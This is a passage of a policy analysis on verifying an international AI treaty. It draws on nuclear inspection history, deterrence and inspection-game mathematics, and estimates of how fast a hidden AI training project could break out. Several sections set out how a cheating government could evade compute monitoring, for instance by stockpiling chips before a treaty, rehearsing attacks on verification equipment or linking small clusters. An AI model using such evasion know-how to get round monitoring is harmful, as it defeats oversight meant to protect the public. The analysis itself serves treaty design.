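Iraq is the worst failure. For most of the 1980s it ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared reactors, with some of the work done in neighbouring buildings at the same site, Tuwaitha. American intelligence detected the programme shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, but inspectors learned its size only after Iraq's defeat gave them access, roughly nine years after the programme began. The risk of detection plainly did not deter Saddam Hussein, and he seems to have had little reason to fear it, since inspectors looked only at what Iraq had declared. If he had not invaded Kuwait, he might have had a bomb within a few years.

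North Korea is almost the reverse. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and found within months that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. American satellite images pointed them to hidden sites. The inspectors caught North Korea quickly, although by then it might already have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for eight years. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors had caught it.

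Libya began buying centrifuge technology on the black market in the 1990s without the IAEA noticing. Western intelligence agencies infiltrated the supplier's network and in October 2003 intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya gave up the programme two months later. It had been running in earnest for about eight years and was still far from producing a bomb.

Syria secretly built a reactor suited to making plutonium. Israeli intelligence identified it in 2007, about six years after construction began, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, before it had started up. The IAEA did not formally find Syria in non-compliance until 2011. The reactor was found and destroyed in time, but only because Israel acted alone on its own intelligence.

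Iran hid nuclear experiments for about eighteen years. An opposition group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, though Baker is persuaded that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Western intelligence agencies found a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, while Iran was still building it. Iran declared Fordow in 2009, reportedly because it had learned that the agencies knew about it. Both discoveries came before the plants had enriched any uranium.

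Iran also provides the best evidence that being caught can change a government's mind. American intelligence and the IAEA say that it halted its work on a warhead in 2003, and a 2007 US intelligence estimate attributed this to scrutiny and pressure after its secret sites were exposed. Israel and some experts think that Iran secretly continued important parts of the programme. The US had also just invaded neighbouring Iraq, which may have influenced Iran more than inspections did.

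### Two readings of the same record

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification for lessons about AI treaties and judged it fairly positively. He found no known major failure of the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of agreement: those against the spread of weapons, those between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. As far as anyone knows, no state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, and none has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT. The failures came under earlier, weaker systems, especially the original safeguards, which were not designed to find secret plants.

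Baker also examines a Russian missile that broke the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for which Nitze gave his definition of effective verification. The United States accused Russia of the violation about five years after Russia began developing the missile. The accusation still came two years before testing apparently ended, and five years after it Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough. By Nitze's standard it probably was, although Russia kept the missile and the treaty collapsed.

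Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, is much more sceptical. Of the cheating in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, he credits the IAEA with detecting only North Korea's. He adds that the agency appears to have met its timeliness goals in all four countries while the cheating went on. Inspectors can check all declared material on schedule and still miss a weapons programme elsewhere.

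Roberts's deeper complaint is that a government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can ignore, delay or live with the consequences. He notes that Iran delayed action against it by attacking the credibility of secret intelligence. The latest events fit his argument. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any action there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

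Roberts and Baker disagree less about the facts than about whom to credit. Roberts judges the inspectors, while Baker judges the whole system, including the intelligence agencies, which he considers irreplaceable for finding secret plants. The timing condition doesn't depend on who detects the cheating, so Baker's approach is more useful here. But his results slightly overstate how well the system worked. The war over Kuwait exposed Iraq's program, and North Korea counts as a success only because it left the NPT before it tested a bomb, even though it made its first plutonium while still a member.

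Baker advises setting up a limited verification system for AI early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly. Nuclear safeguards improved this way, but only after the shock of discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme, and states then had to accept the stronger rules one by one. The approach depends on the first serious failure being survivable. The failure in Iraq was survivable because the programme had not yet produced a bomb.

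### Why the record cannot settle whether detection deters

Some cheating may have stayed secret, though Baker doubts that much has, because governments that get the bomb usually want others to know, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. Governments that considered cheating and decided against it are harder to count. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT. Nobody can calculate from that count how often deterrence works without knowing how many other members were tempted, and most may never have wanted a bomb.

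The clean record at declared plants is ambiguous for the same reason. Inspections may have deterred governments, or secret plants may have looked like the better option. The cheats built separate facilities when they could have stolen material from plants they already had, which suggests that inspections had some effect. Iraq planned to take safeguarded reactor fuel during the Kuwait crisis but never carried the plan out. In 2004 South Korea, which was bringing the stricter Additional Protocol into force, admitted to enrichment experiments it had failed to report. Roberts accepts that in this case the system worked roughly as its supporters had hoped.

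The protocol has barely been tested, so there is very little evidence about how well the strongest nuclear safeguards would catch or deter a determined cheat. By Baker's count, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and Iran denies having done so. Inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear work there, but it is unclear how long after the work they found them.

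## When is the risk of being caught enough to deter?

The historical record can't show how often inspections have deterred governments, but theory can at least show how likely detection has to be before cheating is no longer worthwhile. That likelihood depends on what a cheating government stands to gain and lose, and on whether the other parties can still take away the gain after detecting the cheating.

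### The basic condition

Suppose a government is considering a forbidden AI project. Let *G* be what it gains if the project succeeds and *C* what it loses if the others catch it in time, both measured against simply complying, which counts as zero. "In time" means early enough for the response to deny it the whole gain. If the probability of this is *p*, cheating is worth on average

*(1 − p) · G − p · C*

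A government that goes by this average will comply when the result is negative, which means when

*p > G / (G + C)*

The value of *p* needed for compliance depends only on the ratio of gain to cost. If *G* equals *C*, the government complies once *p* exceeds 50 percent. The threshold rises to 90 percent if *G* is nine times *C*, and to 99 percent if *G* is 99 times *C*. When the gain is already much larger than the cost, making it ten times larger means the verifier has to cut the chance of escape to about a tenth of what it was.

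Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control and adds false alarms. If an innocent government faces a false accusation with probability *a* and loses *F* from each one, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises to *(G + aF) / (G + C)*. With *G* equal to *C*, a 20 percent false alarm rate and a false accusation half as damaging as a true one, the required probability rises from 50 to 55 percent, because a government that complies can still be accused. Lowering an alarm threshold to catch more cheats, as Lyman suggested for plutonium plants, also causes more false alarms, which weakens the reason to comply.

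Arms control officials have complained that such models treat every state as a potential cheat. Avenhaus replies that showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have a similar problem when parties who distrust each other want to compute something, such as the result of a vote, from their private data without revealing that data. They traditionally designed for one of two opponents. A "semi-honest" party follows the rules but tries to learn extra from the messages it receives. A "malicious" party will break any rule, whatever the consequences. Protection against semi-honest parties takes little computation but is weak, and full protection against malicious ones was often too slow to use.

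*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines a covert adversary as one that is willing to cheat, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies and governments, which would be too embarrassed by exposure to risk it. The deterrence factor, ε, is the guaranteed minimum probability of detecting an attempt to cheat. More precisely, if a strategy would let a party cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties will catch it with probability at least ε × p. Cheating remains possible, and the designer chooses ε to suit the situation.

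In one of their protocols, a higher ε requires more work from the sender. One party has to send the other an encrypted program, and the receiver needs to know that the sender built it honestly. The sender therefore prepares ten versions. The receiver picks nine at random, opens and checks them, and uses the tenth. A sender who tampers with one version escapes only if the receiver leaves that one closed, so ε is about 90 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes about a hundred versions. By the inequality above, the sender has to prepare roughly *1 + G/C* versions to deter cheating, so the work grows in proportion to the temptation to cheat.

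Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applies the idea to AI treaties in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). The paper assumes that the prover, the government being verified, colludes with all its companies and commands some of the world's best hackers. Cankaya thinks that even against such an opponent, verification should not have to make every forbidden computation impossible, because a government that stays in a treaty wants its cheating to remain hidden.

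Suppose a forbidden project has a 1 percent chance of being exposed each day. Over 300 days, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Random sampling of a data centre's workloads can therefore be enough against a covert adversary, who has to avoid exposure every day, even if most forbidden work would pass unnoticed. The same calculation applies to an attacker who doesn't mind being seen and can keep attacking the monitoring equipment until an attack works. If each attack has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is also about 95 percent.

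The calculation assumes that each day's risk is independent of the others, which is optimistic because a disguise that works one day will probably work the next. Cankaya points out that a prover can rehearse in secret on copies of the verification equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably.

The prover also chooses where to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a verification system's chance of catching a violation as roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational prover will cheat there. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of cheating at declared sites but only 30 percent at undeclared ones, *p* is about 30 percent, unless cheating at undeclared sites is much more expensive.

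Finally, the verifier has to know that it has caught someone. A record that fails a check could mean cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray, and a prover who can blame a malfunction has less to fear. But if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a clear finding of error or malice. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a follow-up to Aumann and Lindell, addresses a related problem in cryptography. Its protocol gives the honest party a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Public proof raises *C*, so a lower probability of detection may be enough to deter. Secret intelligence is much worse at proving cheating to outsiders, as the dispute over Iran showed.

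### Adding time

So far *p* has been a single number, but it depends on how long the verifier has. Suppose that discovery is equally likely in every month of a project that is still hidden, at a constant rate *r*, so that the average detection time is 1/*r*. If breakout time is *B* and response time is *R*, discovery is useful only in the first *B − R* months, and

*p = 1 − e^(−r(B − R))*

If *B* is no longer than *R*, *p* is zero. The formula assumes that the forbidden work begins as soon as the government decides to cheat. The table gives results for an average detection time of six months and a response time of three months.

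| Breakout time | Useful time for discovery | Chance of being caught in time | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 15% | 0.18 × *C* |
| 12 months | 9 months | 78% | 3.5 × *C* |
| 24 months | 21 months | 97% | 32 × *C* |

The last column comes from putting *p* into the deterrence inequality. Solving for breakout time instead, with *D* as the average detection time, gives

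*B > R + D · ln(1 + G/C)*

With the same detection and response times, deterring a state that would gain as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught requires a breakout time of just over 7 months. If the gain is nine times the cost of being caught, deterrence requires about 17 months, and if it is 99 times the cost, about 31. Any breakout time over nine months satisfies the plain timing condition, but at nine months the chance of catching a cheat in time is only 63 percent, which deters cheating only for gains up to 1.7 times the cost. A treaty can therefore meet the timing condition on average and still fail to deter cheating when the gain is large.

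Under the formula, cutting the response time by a month always lowers the required breakout time by a month. Faster detection helps more when the gain from cheating is larger relative to the loss from being caught. If the gain is nine times the loss, cutting the average detection time from six months to three lowers the required breakout time from 17 months to 10.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) builds the same formula into an economic model of two rival countries that pause AI development. One country is six months behind and would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. If the leader discovers the work, it resumes its own development. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance 3.2, and the race that follows discovery 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undiscovered and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, which puts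 the threshold chance of being caught at 32 percent. Gan assumes the leader responds immediately, so detection at any point in the twelve months is early enough, and an average detection time of about 31 months is enough to deter. That average badly fails the plain timing condition, but cheating is still not worthwhile because the gain is less than half the loss.

Gan chose these values for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides some of them. In this example, with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

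Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the treaty is worth to that country. During Gan's pause both countries keep adding chips, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The monitoring needed to deter the follower roughly doubles over those two years. In the example, both countries are willing to pay for it until about month 19, or until month 11 if the response takes two months. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never agree to it.

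A constant rate assumes that a project hidden for twenty months is as likely to be found in the next month as one that has just begun. In reality, the risk might peak during construction, or grow as more people learn the secret. A constant rate also implies that every project is eventually found. If one project in five is so well hidden that nobody would ever find it, *p* can't exceed 80 percent however long breakout takes, and a gain nine times the loss from being caught can't be deterred. The 97 percent in the table is therefore probably too optimistic for undeclared sites.

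### Why inspectors randomise and announce their odds

If inspectors come on known dates, a government can start cheating just after a visit, so the rate of discovery isn't constant. Mathematicians have studied this problem since arms control planners took it up in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which studies how an inspector with limited resources fares against someone who plans around the inspections.

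Avenhaus illustrates the basic result with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50 (the amounts are invented). Everyone would ride free if nobody checked, and everyone would pay if inspectors checked every passenger, which would make the checks a waste of money. In the stable outcome, inspectors check 5 percent of passengers at random, which makes paying and dodging equally expensive on average, and 2.5 percent of passengers dodge, just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks.

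Games like this have a property known as the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds it in a model of an auditor checking the work of a "solver". A larger penalty for the solver leads the auditor to check less often, while the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits. For a treaty, this suggests that harsher sanctions could lead inspectors to inspect less often, unless they are bound to keep inspecting.

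Binding inspectors to a plan helps a great deal. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the inspected government can see when one has been used. Suppose there are two years and one inspection, and the government's loss from being caught equals its gain from cheating successfully. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first year with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. A government that cheats in the first year then succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, so its average net gain is a third of the gain from success. If it waits, there is a one-in-three chance that the inspector uses the visit in the first year and leaves it free to cheat in the second, so its average gain is the same.

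If neither side can commit, the government sometimes cheats in the first year, because inspectors who were sure of its honesty would have no reason to inspect. If the inspector publicly commits to the same one-third probability but keeps the date secret, the government complies for as long as an inspection remains. Avenhaus reaches a similar result for false alarms. Inspecting a state that always complies brings the inspector only false alarms, so full compliance is stable only if the inspector has committed to inspecting anyway.

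Von Stengel's example also shows the weakness of a fixed quota of visits. Once inspectors have used their last visit, the government can cheat safely until the next period begins. The quotas of three or seven visits a year that Moscow and Washington discussed in 1963 could have had this problem.

Inspectors don't always need to randomise their visits. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates games in which the inspector wants to shorten the average delay before discovery from "critical time" games, in which discovery counts only before a deadline. It traces the deadline to the IAEA's conversion times. Suppose inspectors make one thorough visit at the end of each year and one extra visit during it. Against a cheat who watches and adapts, the average delay is six months whether the extra visit is random or publicly fixed at mid-year. But if discovery has to come within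 three months, a cheat who knows the date can start in January and won't be discovered in time. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies employers who inspect an employee's long project. It finds that regular inspections work best when effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones when it mainly prevents a breakdown. An AI treaty looks more like the second case, and the timing condition is a deadline, so surprise probably matters.

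### How realistic the assumptions are

The inequality treats a state as a single decision-maker that compares average gains and losses. Cankaya's case of a government colluding with companies is the hardest to detect, but in one respect it is the easiest to deter, because those who decide to cheat also bear the penalty. If a security service or company cheats without the leader's knowledge, it might enjoy much of the gain while the penalty falls on the country as a whole, so its own *C* could be close to zero.

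Compliance may also mean a loss for a leader who expects to fall behind or lose power. If that loss is *L*, the threshold becomes *(G + L) / (G + C)*. With *G* equal to *C* and *L* half as large, it rises from 50 to 75 percent, and once *L* reaches *C*, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. A government that believes its rival is cheating may face a similar choice. In Gan's example, waiting while the other country advances is worth 0.6 and racing is worth 1.0, so a government convinced that its rival is cheating will cheat too, even if it is sure to be caught. Verification therefore has to reassure governments that their rivals are complying, as well as deter them from cheating.

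A government also acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be far off. It knows its hiding place but may not know the verifier's sources. A source that the government doesn't suspect may expose its cheating but can't deter it, and revealing the source would help the next cheat evade it. Aumann and Lindell can prove that their deterrence factor holds against every possible strategy, but treaty inspectors have no comparable proof.

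Deterrence also depends on how likely governments are to punish a cheat they catch in time. Suppose they act on a timely discovery only with probability *s*, and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain unpunished. The condition becomes *p · s > G / (G + C)*. With a breakout time of twelve months, the 78 percent in the table would deter cheating when the gain equals the penalty. But if governments act only 60 percent of the time, the effective figure drops to 47 percent, below the 50 percent needed. Better detection can't make up for a low *s*, since the product can never be larger than *s*. A good deal of work on AI verification stops at detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, states that it doesn't specify what response would deter.

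### When the cheat keeps the gain

The argument depends on discovery taking the gain away. If the cheat suffers the penalty *C* but keeps the whole gain *G*, cheating is worth *G − p · C*, and deterrence requires *p > G/C*. When *G* is at least as large as *C*, no probability is high enough, because even a cheat that is certain to be caught does no worse than it would by complying. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who are less deterred if they can keep the money after being caught. The strictest version of their definition therefore requires that a party caught cheating learn nothing.

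Often a cheat will keep only part of the gain. If it keeps a share *k*, the condition is

*p > G / ((1 − k) · G + C)*

| Gain | Keeps nothing | Keeps a tenth | Keeps half | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of *C* | 33% | 34% | 40% | 50% |
| Equal to *C* | 50% | 53% | 67% | impossible |
| 9 × *C* | 90% | 99% | impossible | impossible |
| 99 × *C* | 99% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

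Deterrence is possible only if *C* is larger than *k · G*. When the gain is nine times the cost, a cheater that keeps a ninth of the gain after being caught is no worse off than if it had complied. This could easily matter for AI, since a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, and nobody can confiscate what researchers have learned.

If the gain is a decisive advantage, the others can no longer punish its holder, so *C* disappears too. A cheater that reaches this point before the response takes effect gets *G* whether or not anyone has noticed, so raising the chance of discovery deters nobody unless discovery comes early enough to stop the project. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that agreements resting on verification alone would become unstable if states believed such an advantage was within reach. It adds that,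 with nearly instant verification, the cheater would have to finish the decisive step very quickly, perhaps within hours. To stop the cheater in that time, the other states would have to respond just as fast.

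## How long would a forbidden AI project take?

For uranium, an engineer can calculate breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. AI has no formula that reliable, though part of the calculation is simple division. A government building a forbidden model has to get enough chips and somewhere to run them, train the model, and then refine it until it does what the government wants. Models that the treaty still permits give the government a head start on training and refinement. The IAEA's conversion time assumes that a cheat has prepared everything except the material. The closest AI equivalent is the time a government needs once it has the chips, which can be very short.

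### Training time

Training time depends on the size of the run, the number of chips and how fast they work. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, by a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, rates Nvidia's H100 chip at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. With 16-bit numbers, that comes to about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a training run gets 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Then

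*training time in seconds = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)*

| H100-equivalents | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. But large clusters lose time to breakdowns, and the times in the table are for a run that works the first time. A team that doesn't already know the recipe will need experiments and probably some failed runs, so the whole project takes longer than its final run.

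Even so, the table is discouraging for a verifier who hopes to catch the training itself. Under the last section's assumptions of an average detection time of six months and a response time of three, verifiers would have six and a half months to detect a 10^26 run on 10,000 chips in time to stop it, and about a 66 percent chance of doing so. With 100,000 chips, the chance is zero because the run ends in a month, before verifiers could complete a response. They would have to notice the missing chips or the construction of the building before training starts.

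### Getting the chips

A government that already owns chips can divert some of them from lawful work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million worldwide. Part of China's supply is computing power that Chinese users rent over the internet, which a government could not simply move to a secret site. But 10,000 chips would be less than 0.4 percent of China's total.

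Buying chips in secret is slower but clearly possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Those chips presumably went to many buyers over several years, so the total doesn't show how fast one project could collect them. But single orders can be large. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. At 40 percent use, those chips could complete a 10^24 run in 12 days, but a 10^26 run would take more than three years.

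Smuggling chips would be harder under a treaty if both Washington and Beijing policed the sellers. But a government that expects to sign a treaty can start hiding chips beforehand, when doing so breaks no treaty rules. Collecting the chips may be the slowest part of the project, and if it happens before the treaty begins, the verifier can observe only the shorter remaining part of the breakout time.

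### Refinement and the head start

Developers keep training a model after the main run, for example by setting it problems and rewarding good answers. The computation this takes varies a lot. Suppose a project downloads DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and uses a tenth of that amount to refine it. A thousand chips could do this in 12 days. Sixteen chips would need two years, which is slow but possible.

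R1 is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work, so no treaty can recall it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that the models perform close to the frontier. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract capabilities is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Even a model with private weights can therefore give outsiders a head start, if they can ask it enough questions.

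A permitted model gives a forbidden project a head start, somewhat as Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium would for a bomb, though with much less of the work already done. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP accounts for at most a tenth of the computation in a 10^26 FLOP run, and the project may not be able to build on it directly. The model helps more by letting the project skip other work, because staff can study how it works, train on its answers and use it to write their software. This head start matters much more if AI can speed up AI research, which could make the final stretch of the project the fastest.

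The head start also grows while governments negotiate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A treaty banning new training runs of that size would leave existing models in place unless it also required their owners to delete them.

### What happens to a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts the improvement at about threefold a year. If that continued under a treaty, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 10^25 after two.

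| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 12 days |

After about four years and two months, the same capability fits under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a government could reach it without breaking the rule. To keep the capability equally far out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

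The table also shows why a cheat with few chips should wait. A project with 1,000 chips that starts today finishes in eight years. If it waits two years and then trains with better methods, it finishes in just under three years, including the wait. Waiting is lawful if the chips are not hidden, so inspectors would have nothing to find for most of that breakout time.

The threefold figure describes a period when researchers published freely and had more chips to experiment with every year. A treaty would change both. If it slowed the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, a hundredfold fall in the computation needed would take about 25 years instead of four. Nobody knows whether a treaty could slow it that much, because some improvements come from huge experiments that a treaty could stop, but others need only a good idea and a few chips.

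### The MIRI agreement's limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with this problem in mind. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computers or most small laboratories.

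The limits on cluster size and training compute fit together reasonably well, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need about five years for a 10^24 FLOP run. It could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, though, with no inspectors present. A more ambitious cheater could link many small clusters. A hundred of them would hold 1,600 chips, cost about $50 million and complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 18 days if they worked together perfectly. Over ordinary internet connections they would be slower, perhaps much slower.

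The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B were trained with four to five times as much computation as it allows. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They also expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, by the time a treaty takes effect.

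Without limits on research, better methods would make the chip limits ineffective within a few years, so the draft also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) or that would undermine verification. This ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, since a research project can consist of a few people and a whiteboard. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

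The draft has to cover other countries too. MIRI's researchers think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, they think the next closest country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover the time developers not bound by a pause would need to reach the frontier, but not the unknown additional time to reach superintelligence.

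The draft does less about open withdrawal. It puts chips under monitoring but leaves them running, so a government that expels the inspectors still has the chips. China's entire supply, if somehow available for one run, could do 10^26 FLOP in about a day. MIRI's researchers admit that the remaining chips may make breakout time too short, and they estimate that removing chips and chip factories could lengthen it to a decade or more. Whether the chips and factories are removed matters far more than whether the limit is 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

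### A pause defined by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would have governments first choose how long a cheat should need (the breakout time), as the negotiators did with Iran, and then set limits to match. Its target is at least two to three years for a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted models to reach dangerous capabilities. "Dangerous" here means AI that can do AI research entirely on its own, or that can help people attack others with biological weapons.

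The target includes a safety margin because the proposal assumes that any estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. It aims for confidence in at least one real year, since institutions are slow. A pause designed for three years would still be useful if it gave only one, but one designed for a single year might give only four months.

The ceiling on permitted models would move, sometimes downward. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority in charge might order the best permitted model deleted and fall back to the previous one. If somebody released a model above the ceiling, the authority could instead reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold. Chips and models are interchangeable to some extent, since a weaker permitted model with twice as many chips might give about the same breakout time as a stronger one with half as many.

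The author thought that full automation of AI research was only one to two years away at the current pace, so making a forbidden project take two to three years would require undoing some existing progress. The author suggested deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deletion can't push anyone further back than the best open-weight models, which the author put six to eight months behind the leaders. That would make the project take roughly one and a half to two and two-thirds years at the current pace. Deleting every closed model might therefore still miss the target, in which case the rest of the delay would have to come from reducing the number of chips available.

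This is a better way to state the goal than a fixed FLOP limit, because it specifies the quantity that the timing condition uses. It is also much harder to put into practice. Iran and its opponents could argue over centrifuge counts, but they agreed on the physics of enrichment. Governments have no agreed method for measuring how far a model is from automating research, and each adjustment would give the losers a reason to dispute the measurement. A company or country told to delete its best model would certainly dispute it. A treaty would probably still need limits in FLOP and chips, with breakout time as the reason for revising them.

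### Plan A's covert project

The fullest estimates for a secret project come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by Larsen, Dean and four colleagues. In Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. One branch follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development.

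By the earlier arithmetic, 500,000 chips can do a 10^26 run in six days, but that is one run with a known recipe. The project in the scenario appears to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, even though an unrestricted race would have got there in 2031. It takes far longer than a single run because the project has to discover how to build something nobody has built, which requires a great many experiments.

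One reader asked why the project should need more than ten years to do what looked like one year of work. The scenario's side replied that computing power drives progress and the project has very little. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of further research topics published the next day, gives a best guess that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to get through the period of rapid AI progress, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

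How long a hidden project would take depends heavily on what it is compared with. Assuming that every further tenfold cut also slows the work sixfold, the table gives rough estimates of how long the project would need to match one year's work by a single developer with 10 million chips, and by all 100 million chips if they were all doing research.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compared with one large developer | Compared with the whole industry |
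|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10 years | 60 years |
| 1.5 million | 4 years | 26 years |
| 3 million | 2.5 years | 15 years |

The scenario's estimate of about fourteen years for 500,000 chips is near the bottom of this range. A cautious verifier should plan around the first column, because Plan A requires developers to publish their methods, which a secret project could read instead of repeating the whole industry's work. Using 3.5 instead of 6 would cut the ten years in the first row to about five.

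The number of hidden chips is therefore a crucial estimate. The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China and the United States carry out their parts competently. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the discussion of the follow-up list, readers and the AI Futures Project give the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the branch, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project.

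Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how investigators would trace chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would look for the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The post estimates that they could account for 98.5 percent of chips, and that a government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is more optimistic than the first column of the table, so the estimate must depend on more than the government having fewer chips than one rival.

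A secret project wins only if it stays hidden and is fast enough, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent in this scenario. It concludes that such a project would not be worth attempting, but that doesn't quite follow. If every failed project were caught, a 10 percent chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile only if the gain from winning were more than nine times the loss from being caught. Some projects, however, would be too slow but never caught, and a government whose failure stays secret loses only the money it spent. One commenter also pointed out that China might gain just from slowing the United States down, with the secret project as a bonus.

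Other details could help the verifier. Chips may last only about five years in heavy use, so a fourteen-year project might need replacements, and each secret delivery would be another chance to be noticed. In the scenario, better verification tools expected by 2040, including lie detectors, would also help rule out a secret project of this size, though some of those tools don't exist yet.

Leaked model weights would shorten a forbidden project more than a few extra chips would. In the scenario's default course, which has no slowdown, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives this as a reason to keep the most capable models' weights secret. A project that stole or downloaded such a model would skip most of the long research phase, so its shortage of chips would slow only the remaining work.

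### Ways to lengthen breakout time

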